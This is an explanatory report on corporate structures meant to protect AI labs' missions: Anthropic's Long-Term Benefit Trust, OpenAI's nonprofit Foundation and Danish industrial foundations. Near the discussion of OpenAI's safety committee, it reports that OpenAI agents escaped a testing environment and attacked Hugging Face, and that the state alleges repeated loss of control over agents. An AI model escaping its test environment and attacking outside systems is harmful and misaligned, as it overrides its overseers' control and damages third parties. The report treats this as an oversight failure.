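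Some of the total may never come due. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of an earlier total of $895.4 billion depended on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to raise money, or came from contracts with a right to terminate. But only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion was due in the first year, so Anthropic has little room to cut its bills in the short run.

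The largest cloud contracts are much firmer. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The payments are due as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic can end an agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also cancel undelivered parts of the Microsoft deal. If Anthropic stopped selling a model on safety grounds, it would still owe all the minimum payments.

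Anthropic's customers have much weaker obligations than the company does. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

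Anthropic's cash and spending give a rough estimate of how long its money would last. It had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and the private share sale, for a total of about $248 billion. It has committed to spend $70.7 billion in the first year and then an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Its other costs, such as salaries, ran at roughly $23 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

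If Anthropic stopped all sales and raised no more money, its cash would last a little over two years. A six-month halt would cost it about $34 billion in revenue at the third-quarter pace, equal to about 14% of its cash. The company could therefore afford a short pause, more easily because it raised so much money, but if it stopped selling permanently, its bills would continue long after the cash ran out.

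A cautious lab would be more likely to withhold a new model and keep selling its old ones. If Anthropic's revenue held steady at about $68 billion a year, its cash would last until late 2030. But revenue would probably fall as rivals released better models and customers switched to them. Dario Amodei has said the company plans its purchases around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth. This leaves room for disappointing sales, but even a low-growth scenario assumes that the company keeps selling.

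Investors might lend or invest more to carry Anthropic through a pause. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. But investors who fund rapid growth may not fund a long pause. A pause would also probably lower the share price, so raising the same amount by issuing new shares would dilute existing shareholders more.

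During a pause, Anthropic could still use much of the computing capacity it has to pay for anyway on safety research, for as long as its cash lasted. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and only $2.4 billion on serving customers.

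## Giving board seats to a trust: Anthropic before its listing

Anthropic planned from the start for a body to protect its mission, and its 2021 Series A funding documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023), the company spent the time in between looking for members and having lawyers search the design for weaknesses. When it closed its Series C round in May 2023, it amended its charter and gave the committee's role to a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

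Anthropic wanted the trust because public benefit status let its directors consider the public's interests but left stockholders to choose the directors. Customers, staff and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic called the trust "a different kind of stockholder". It expected the trust to leave ordinary business alone and prepare for extreme events, for example by giving the company's leaders reason to test new models for catastrophic risks before racing to market.

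### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named people, who can take them to court for doing it badly. A purpose trust has a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to hold the trustees to it. Under Delaware's trust statute, these enforcers can be named in the trust agreement. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The minimum holding period makes it harder to buy shares just to sue the trustees. Members of the public cannot sue them. If Anthropic had set up a charitable trust, a state attorney general could have acted on the public's behalf.

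The trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic balances the same three interests its directors have to balance, including stockholders' returns, rather than simply to make the company as safe as possible. Stockholders who thought the trustees had ignored the company's finances could try to enforce that duty, although a duty to balance interests gives the trustees wide discretion. Anthropic has also changed the wording of its purpose once. Its 2021 charter committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026).

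The trust has seats for five voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with narrow duties that keep the trust under Delaware's law and courts. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen new ones, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Management therefore has a say in who oversees it, but no veto. Trustees serve one-year terms, and their fellow trustees decide whether to keep them. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

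### What the trust can and cannot do

The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T. According to Anthropic's registration statement, this stock carries the right to elect and remove certain directors, but no claim on profits and no vote on general matters. Selling new shares does not dilute this right, because it covers a fixed number of seats rather than a percentage of votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management.

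If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they considered dangerous, they could advise the board against it. If the board went ahead, the trustees could replace the directors they had chosen, but the new directors would owe the same legal duties and would have to reach their own judgement. The trust is therefore better suited to choosing careful directors in advance than to stopping an imminent release.

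The trustees also depend on the company for much of their information. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement that lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse some requests, for example to protect confidential customer information or avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit.

Anthropic must warn the trust before certain major steps. Two examples, according to loops, are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitored AI companies for the project AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in June 2024. He reports in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) that the trust would get five calendar days' notice of a transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. In those five days, the trustees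 would have to meet, take advice and persuade or replace their directors.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block important decisions. But the lawyers' account and loops' reading of the charter mention only advance notice of such decisions, so the trust would have to block them through its directors.

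### From one seat to a majority

Under the 2023 design, the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and finally three. It would gain the third seat on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Outside investment, which usually reduces founders' control, therefore sped up the transfer of control to the trust. Anthropic raised the money so quickly that the trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024, two and a half years before the deadline.

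The trust was much slower to use its rights.

| Date | Seats the trust could fill | Directors it had in place |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Mid-April 2026 | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| Early October 2026 | 4 of 7 | 3 |

The trust was due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice until May 2024, when it named the software executive Jay Kreps. The trust later chose Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Its appointees became a majority of the board only on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By then the trust had held the right to a majority for 17 months.

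That majority lasted only weeks. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still vacant on October 7. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties if he sits on the board and has no conflict of interest, so he could have decided most questions if the two groups had disagreed. During those months, Anthropic was preparing to go public and amended its charter. Nothing shows that the board did split this way, and the trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

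The trust chose four experienced executives, none of whom came from AI safety research. Liddell had also been a government official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that he and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed for its IPO. Narasimhan, who heads a drug company, has at least worked in an industry that cannot sell a product until tests show it is safe enough.

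### Who the trustees were

The first five trustees were:

- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chair of the trust
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend
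- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

Christiano was the only trustee known mainly for technical research on AI safety. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and in June 2024 Stein-Perlman complained that the trust had not replaced either of them.

By September 2026, Shah was the only one of the original five trustees left. He served with Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July. The three had the right to choose most of Anthropic's board. In October the trust added the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, which still left one trustee seat empty (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

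The registration statement describes the trustees as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Expertise in AI safety is hard to find among the four who were serving when Anthropic filed it. The trust's main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may be good at that. They can also ask the company for resources. But if managers said a model was safe and the technical evidence was disputed, these trustees would have to rely on others to judge whether the managers were right.

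The fifth seat had become vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees can't hold a financial stake in Anthropic while they serve, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job there has a reason not to upset its managers. Kahn reports nothing to suggest this affected Cuéllar's decisions. Banning trustees from working for the company for a few years after they leave the trust would remove the doubt.

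### What the trust is reported to have influenced

Apart from choosing directors, the trust has mostly given advice. One formal role concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties Anthropic's safety precautions to its models' capabilities. Under the 2023 version, the board had to consult the trust before approving any change, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees could object to a weaker policy, but the board did not need their consent.

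The trust also contributed a public commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its progress towards its stated purpose. None of this shows that the trustees changed a particular decision. Their private advice may have done so, but outsiders cannot tell.

### How stockholders could undo the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes to the trust or its powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent.

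Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe". It reasoned that the trust was an experiment, that people rarely get such a design right the first time, and that stockholders needed a way out if it went wrong. The required supermajority would grow with the trust's power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. The strength of this safeguard depended on the exact percentages, which Anthropic did not include when it announced the trust in 2023.

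The charter that Stein-Perlman obtained contained them. Stockholders could reach the threshold in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025.

| Way to reach the threshold | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by group | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
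| One combined vote | 75% of all general votes | 85% of all general votes |

Neither count included non-voting preferred stock or the trust's own shares. By Stein-Perlman's reading, a charter amendment that changed the trust's powers also needed support from 75% of the directors. On a full board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the three chosen by the trust. The trust would lose much of this protection if it left its seats empty.

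Under the 85% rule, stockholders with just over 15% of the votes could save the trust. The founders probably had that many. Before the listing they had no extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, and Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. If the other six founders held similar stakes, the seven together owned about 14% of the company. They would have had about 19% of the votes, because Amazon and Google held roughly 28% of the company in shares without general votes. Separate votes by group would also have failed without the founders, because they required the support of 75% of the founders' stock.

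Under these rules, investors probably could not have removed the trust if the founders were united against doing so. If the founders had also turned against the trust, it would have been much weaker. The early investors, who included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety work, could then have blocked its removal in separate votes by group, which required the consent of the holders of half the Series A stock. But the combined vote could have bypassed them too.

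The charter governed only what the holder of the Class T stock could do, so its percentages did not settle the matter. The trust agreement determined who the trustees were and how they could lose their positions. If stockholders could change that agreement on their own, they might install new trustees without changing the trust's right to elect directors. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter and the trust agreement used the same amendment procedures, which suggests similar thresholds, but outsiders could not check this.

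By October 2026, loops could find no clause in the newly amended charter that let stockholders override the trust. Under the charter, Class T stock could become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. The trust also appeared to be party to an unpublished voting agreement, which might have restricted its choice of directors.

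### The charge that the trust was powerless

Before he saw the charter, Stein-Perlman had argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that the public information was consistent with a trust that would lose its powers as soon as it displeased stockholders. Amazon and Google might hold enough shares to make a supermajority easy to reach. Stockholders might never need to hold the vote, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid any conflict. He also inferred from Anthropic's silence that the details were probably weak, since he saw little harm in publishing a few percentages. He objected to the secrecy, but he did not claim that the trust should have as much power as possible, and he accepted that others might need to intervene if it broke down.

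Readers of the post disagreed about what would count as an answer. One argued that few boards and similar structures work well, especially in extreme cases, so outsiders should expect little from this one until they see strong evidence. Another distinguished a structure that is ineffective by design from one that is sound on paper but fails in practice.

Later evidence about the trust's design mostly favoured Anthropic. The 2024 charter excluded non-voting preferred stock from the override, and Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock, so the two largest strategic investors had much less influence over the trust than Stein-Perlman had feared. He had also worried that the stockholders' right to enforce the trust was a loophole. Someone independent of Anthropic told him that this right was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the trust's rules, though he had not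 verified this. After looking further into who held the stock, he tentatively called the override thresholds "super reasonable". The override remained, and Fortune was still calling it a "kill switch" in June 2026.

His point about deterrence is harder to dismiss. An 85% vote against the trustees would be difficult to organise if they objected to one risky model, because the founders and some investors might share their concern. It would be easier after a long and expensive halt that founders, staff and investors all opposed. The trustees would know this, and might hesitate to act just when the company most needed someone to resist commercial pressure.

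The trust's record gave more support to the sceptics. Its board seats stayed empty for long periods, as did some trustee positions. When Stein-Perlman wrote his first post, Anthropic had not said publicly whether the trust had elected a director or who its trustees were. Stockholders did not need to override the trust while it left much of its power unused. Anthropic had planned a gradual start so that it could correct mistakes, but that does not explain why the trust took 17 months to fill the seats it was already entitled to.

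Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret until it sought public investors. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its registration statement and included the agreement as an exhibit, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Stein-Perlman had asked for the agreement more than two years earlier. When outsiders could first read it, Anthropic was about to issue the founders' special share, which would change the balance of power around the trust.

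## Keeping a nonprofit in charge: OpenAI

OpenAI started as a charity and let investors in later, whereas Anthropic added a mission guardian to a company that already had shareholders. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI became a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Such a nonprofit has no owners, so nobody could buy control of it. Its directors owed their loyalty to the mission, and if they betrayed it, Delaware's attorney general could sue them on behalf of everyone the mission was meant to benefit.

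### Investors with capped profits and no votes

Donors could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, and a charity cannot sell shares in itself. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited what each of them could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that the subsidiary might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one, and advised them to think of their investment as a donation.

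The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary through a management company that the nonprofit wholly owned. Investors elected none of the directors, and Microsoft had no board seat even though it had committed about $13 billion by 2023. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. OpenAI's nonprofit had more formal power over its business than Anthropic's trust has ever had.

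### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. They did not need anyone else's consent, and Microsoft had almost no warning.

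The directors gave no examples of what Altman had concealed, so employees had little reason to accept the decision. Many also had a lot of money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was unlikely to survive the turmoil. Within three days, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go.

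Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave credible, because they could move together to a company that already supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology. The board could have refused to reinstate Altman and kept full legal control, but almost nobody would have been left working at OpenAI. On November 21, it agreed to take him back.

McCauley and Toner left the board, as did Sutskever, who had changed sides during the revolt. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor became chair. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, and Sutskever left the company two months later.

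WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed Altman's dismissal, attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. It also found that the old board had acted within its authority and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. Gioino, however, writes that the dismissal was reportedly due in part to safety concerns, and that former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. The two accounts overlap, because directors cannot oversee a chief executive's safety decisions if they cannot trust what he tells them.

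Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". Altman stayed, while the directors and several leading researchers who worried most about safety left. Fried was judging the directors by the result. A board with the same legal powers might have done better if it had prepared its case and explained it to staff.

### The plan to take the nonprofit out of control

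Investors' terms soon put pressure on OpenAI to change its structure. Press reports said that investors in a $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 could reclaim their money if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed a PBC that would run the business independently of the nonprofit. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

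The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge this plan because it disposed of a charity's assets. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect those assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. OpenAI had already conceded the main point in early May, when it announced, after prompting by both attorneys general, that the nonprofit would stay in control.

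The campaign Not For Private Gain, which includes lawyers from two AI safety groups, had opposed the original plan and kept pressing for stronger terms. It argued mainly that OpenAI had created the subsidiary only to finance the charity's mission, so investors' need for a better return could not justify weakening the charity. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the plan, and the outcome that October.

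| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors, can remove them, and approves safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Always | Not required | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity, plus all profit above the caps | Equity reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
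| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |

The campaign called the outcome a substantial improvement on the plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it largely consistent with how OpenAI already worked. That fairly describes daily practice, but the nonprofit's legal position clearly weakened. Before 2025 it could direct any business decision, including on prices or lobbying. Now it has to act by changing the directors, except on safety and a short list of protected matters.

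The old structure also excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, so the nonprofit could have kept an AGI system off the market. Microsoft's rights now cover AGI. In the same settlement, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025), which makes OpenAI more dependent on growth.

### What the Foundation can do

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, the Foundation owned 26% of the business, Microsoft owned about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned 47%.

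The Foundation controls the business through a separate class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Class N gives the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the directors of the business. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed with the state, the business also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue more Class N shares. It needs the same approval to create new stock with votes for directors, except for some shares issued in acquisitions.

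Other shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI's corporate filings that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining votes. The Foundation would then choose the replacements, so the other shareholders could punish directors who put the mission first but could not install their own.

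The attorneys general also obtained a rule that directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security issues. This goes well beyond the balancing duty of an ordinary PBC. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, must also approve the company's other safety and security actions.

OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the business or a cut in its Class N rights. This notice gives the state time to go to court, though it is weaker than a veto. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent.

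The clearest advantage of OpenAI's structure over Anthropic's is that a public official with no stake in the company can sue the Foundation for neglecting its mission. Anthropic's trust answers to the company and its stockholders. The weak point of OpenAI's structure is that the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation also has a great deal of money at stake. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand, and its tax filing valued its holding at about $167 billion at the end of that year (Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times). By September 2026 the holding was worth close to $200 billion. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion on paper, 20 times the minimum it planned in March to spend over the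 following year. The loss would affect its charitable work rather than its directors' own wealth, but it would still give them a reason to hesitate before halting a model.

The right to more shares, called a warrant, strengthens that incentive. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's initial stake implied a value of $500 billion for the whole business, so today's shares would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public might need caution. OpenAI argues that the stake and the warrant give the Foundation more to spend on the mission as the business creates more value.

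### The word "safely"

For years OpenAI's tax returns described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to generate a financial return. In its return for 2024, OpenAI dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) notes that the tax authority can use a charity's stated mission to judge whether it still deserves its tax exemption.

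However, the edit did not change OpenAI's legal purpose. The California agreement preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware's attorney general describes that mission as including safe development. Fried expects the missing word to make little difference, because the Foundation still has to focus on safety and keeps its veto. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, treats the edit as part of a longer pattern in which OpenAI dissolved four safety-focused teams in about two years. Losing those teams seems more serious than losing the word, because a committee of part-time directors needs specialists inside the company to tell it what is going wrong.

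### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the board of the business. When the Foundation considers replacing the business's directors, most of its own directors are therefore deciding whether to replace themselves.

The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Both attend the business's board meetings as non-voting observers. The agreements with the attorneys general required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and Christiano's appointment in September 2026 came about six weeks before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he also joined the safety committee, which gives the committee another member who can challenge the company's technical claims.

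OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. This is partly right, because directors who attend both boards know what the business is doing, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to ask. But the same people must consider only the mission in one meeting and balance it against profit in the next. The attorneys general responded by requiring yearly training on these duties. Ellen Aprill, the tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

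Some directors have interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card* says Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. It also puts Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. None of this proves that a director put private gain first, but it does mean that the majority of "independent" directors California requires is a weak assurance when the business's own board judges who is independent.

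### How the safety committee has used its power

After the restructuring, the consumer advocate Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Evidence emerged the following May, when Kolter testified in court that the safety committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its questions had held up others, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the delays happened. The delays show that the committee can impose a commercial cost without provoking another revolt, at least when the delay is short enough to stay out of the news.

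A much harder case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI did not realise for a week that its own models were responsible. On June 27, its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was not required. The power to halt releases did not help because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, but outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

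The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help oversee the business. By September the Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's main legal power is to overrule the PBC on safety.

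California has since sued both the Foundation and the business over the attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and then obstructed the state's investigation. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state sued under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that no charity controls, but the suit requires the Foundation to answer in court for the conduct of the business it controls.

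### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership and reverse its conversion to a for-profit business. On May 18, 2026, a federal jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, ABC News reported.

The verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI going public but did not settle whether it had broken its charitable promises. It also showed that lawsuits by private plaintiffs are a weak way to protect a mission, since even a very rich donor with a strong interest in the case lost because the suit was filed too late. The trial did force OpenAI's directors to testify, and much of what the public knows about the safety committee and the directors' outside interests comes from that testimony.

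### What a listing would do to the Foundation's power

Selling shares to the public would not by itself weaken the Foundation's right to appoint directors. That right comes with the Class N stock, however many ordinary shares OpenAI issues. If OpenAI sold new shares that made up 10% of the company after the sale, a 26% stake would fall to 23.4%, but the Foundation would still appoint the whole board.

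A listing would also let the Foundation sell its ordinary shares easily. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar, writing for a coalition of more than 50 groups, point out that the Foundation could sell all of these shares and still control the business. They present this as a risk investors should know about, but it could help the mission, because a Foundation that had moved its wealth into other assets could halt a model without reducing the money available for its grants.

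But selling would make directors easier to remove. Without the Foundation's votes against them, other shareholders would need only two-thirds of the votes to remove a director, instead of about 90% of those the Foundation does not hold. Activist funds could then threaten up to a third of the board every year. The Foundation could appoint like-minded successors each time, but fewer people might want the job.

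Public shareholders and employees would see the cost of a safety decision almost at once in the share price, and employees' equity helped to defeat the board in 2023. Fried told Gioino that today's directors are "not really constrained any more" than those of 2023, meaning that investors cannot easily stop them. Employees still can by threatening to resign together, which the 2025 agreements do not address. But a listed company would probably have to disclose a halt to an important model, so outsiders would learn more about how the safety committee behaves.

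OpenAI has not said publicly that the Foundation's powers will survive a listing unchanged. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that both the Class N rights and the safety committee's contractual rights will continue. Fried thinks that if the structure lowers the price investors will pay, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to reopen the agreement.

OpenAI's need for money makes that request more likely. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and said the company felt no pressure to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Since then the finances have worsened. Lichtenberg cites reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. OpenAI was also on course to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, compared with the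 $25 billion it had planned.

The attorneys general would have good grounds to refuse. After Anthropic's record offering, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it can't go public while the Foundation stays in charge. It could still argue that its own structure is harder to sell to investors, because the Foundation appoints every director, not just a majority, and must ignore investors' returns whenever safety is at stake.

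## Putting a foundation above a listed company: the long record

A nonprofit that controls a listed company would be rare in the United States, but foundations have controlled listed companies in northern Europe for generations. The model is most common in Denmark. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, estimates that foundation-owned companies employ 5% of Danish workers but account for half of the country's research and development and 70% of the value of its stock market.

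### How an industrial foundation works

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls an operating company. Usually the company's founder gives it the shares and can never take them back. The foundation has no owners, so nobody can buy it or claim its profits. Its board typically chooses new members itself and is legally bound to pursue the purposes in the foundation's charter. Most charters combine two purposes: to preserve and develop the company, and to spend its dividends on a cause such as research or education.

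The company can still sell shares to the public because the foundation keeps the shares that carry the most votes. Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has about 1.07 billion A shares and 3.39 billion B shares, and each A share carries ten times the votes of a B share. The A shares make up 24% of the capital but carry 76% of the votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of them, plus some B shares, through a holding company. The table shows the foundation's stakes in Novo Nordisk and the biotechnology company Novonesis, from Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025*. It also shows the Carlsberg Foundation's stake in the brewer Carlsberg at the end of 2024, from the foundation's *Asset management & investments* (2025).

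| Company | Foundation's share of capital | Foundation's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | 28.1% | 77.3% |
| Carlsberg | 29.6% | 77.3% |
| Novonesis | 25.5% | 63.4% |

If A shares carry ten votes each and B shares carry one, a foundation that holds all the A shares can keep a majority of the votes with just over one-eleventh of the capital, about 9%. Novo Nordisk could sell outsiders more than 7 billion new B shares, twice as many as exist today, before its foundation lost control. By contrast, the founders in the earlier example, who had one vote per share, lost their majority after three or four venture rounds.

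A foundation can keep control of a company for more than a century, as Carlsberg's has. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and left it his brewery, which it received in 1888, according to the foundation's *Our purposes*. The foundation still controls the company. In 2025 it gave away just over 1 billion kroner, about three-quarters of it for basic research, and received 700 million kroner in Carlsberg dividends.

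Danish law makes this control hard to undo. Thomsen explains that a government agency must approve changes to a foundation's charter and any extraordinary decision that could endanger its purposes. The agency can replace the foundation's board, though it rarely does. It cannot overrule ordinary business decisions. The company's other shareholders cannot vote the foundation out, whereas Anthropic's 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders override its trust.

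### How these companies perform

Economists have reason to expect foundations to be bad owners, because a foundation's directors earn nothing extra when the company does well and no hostile buyer can remove them when it does badly. Thomsen and his co-authors have spent years testing whether foundation-owned companies do worse.

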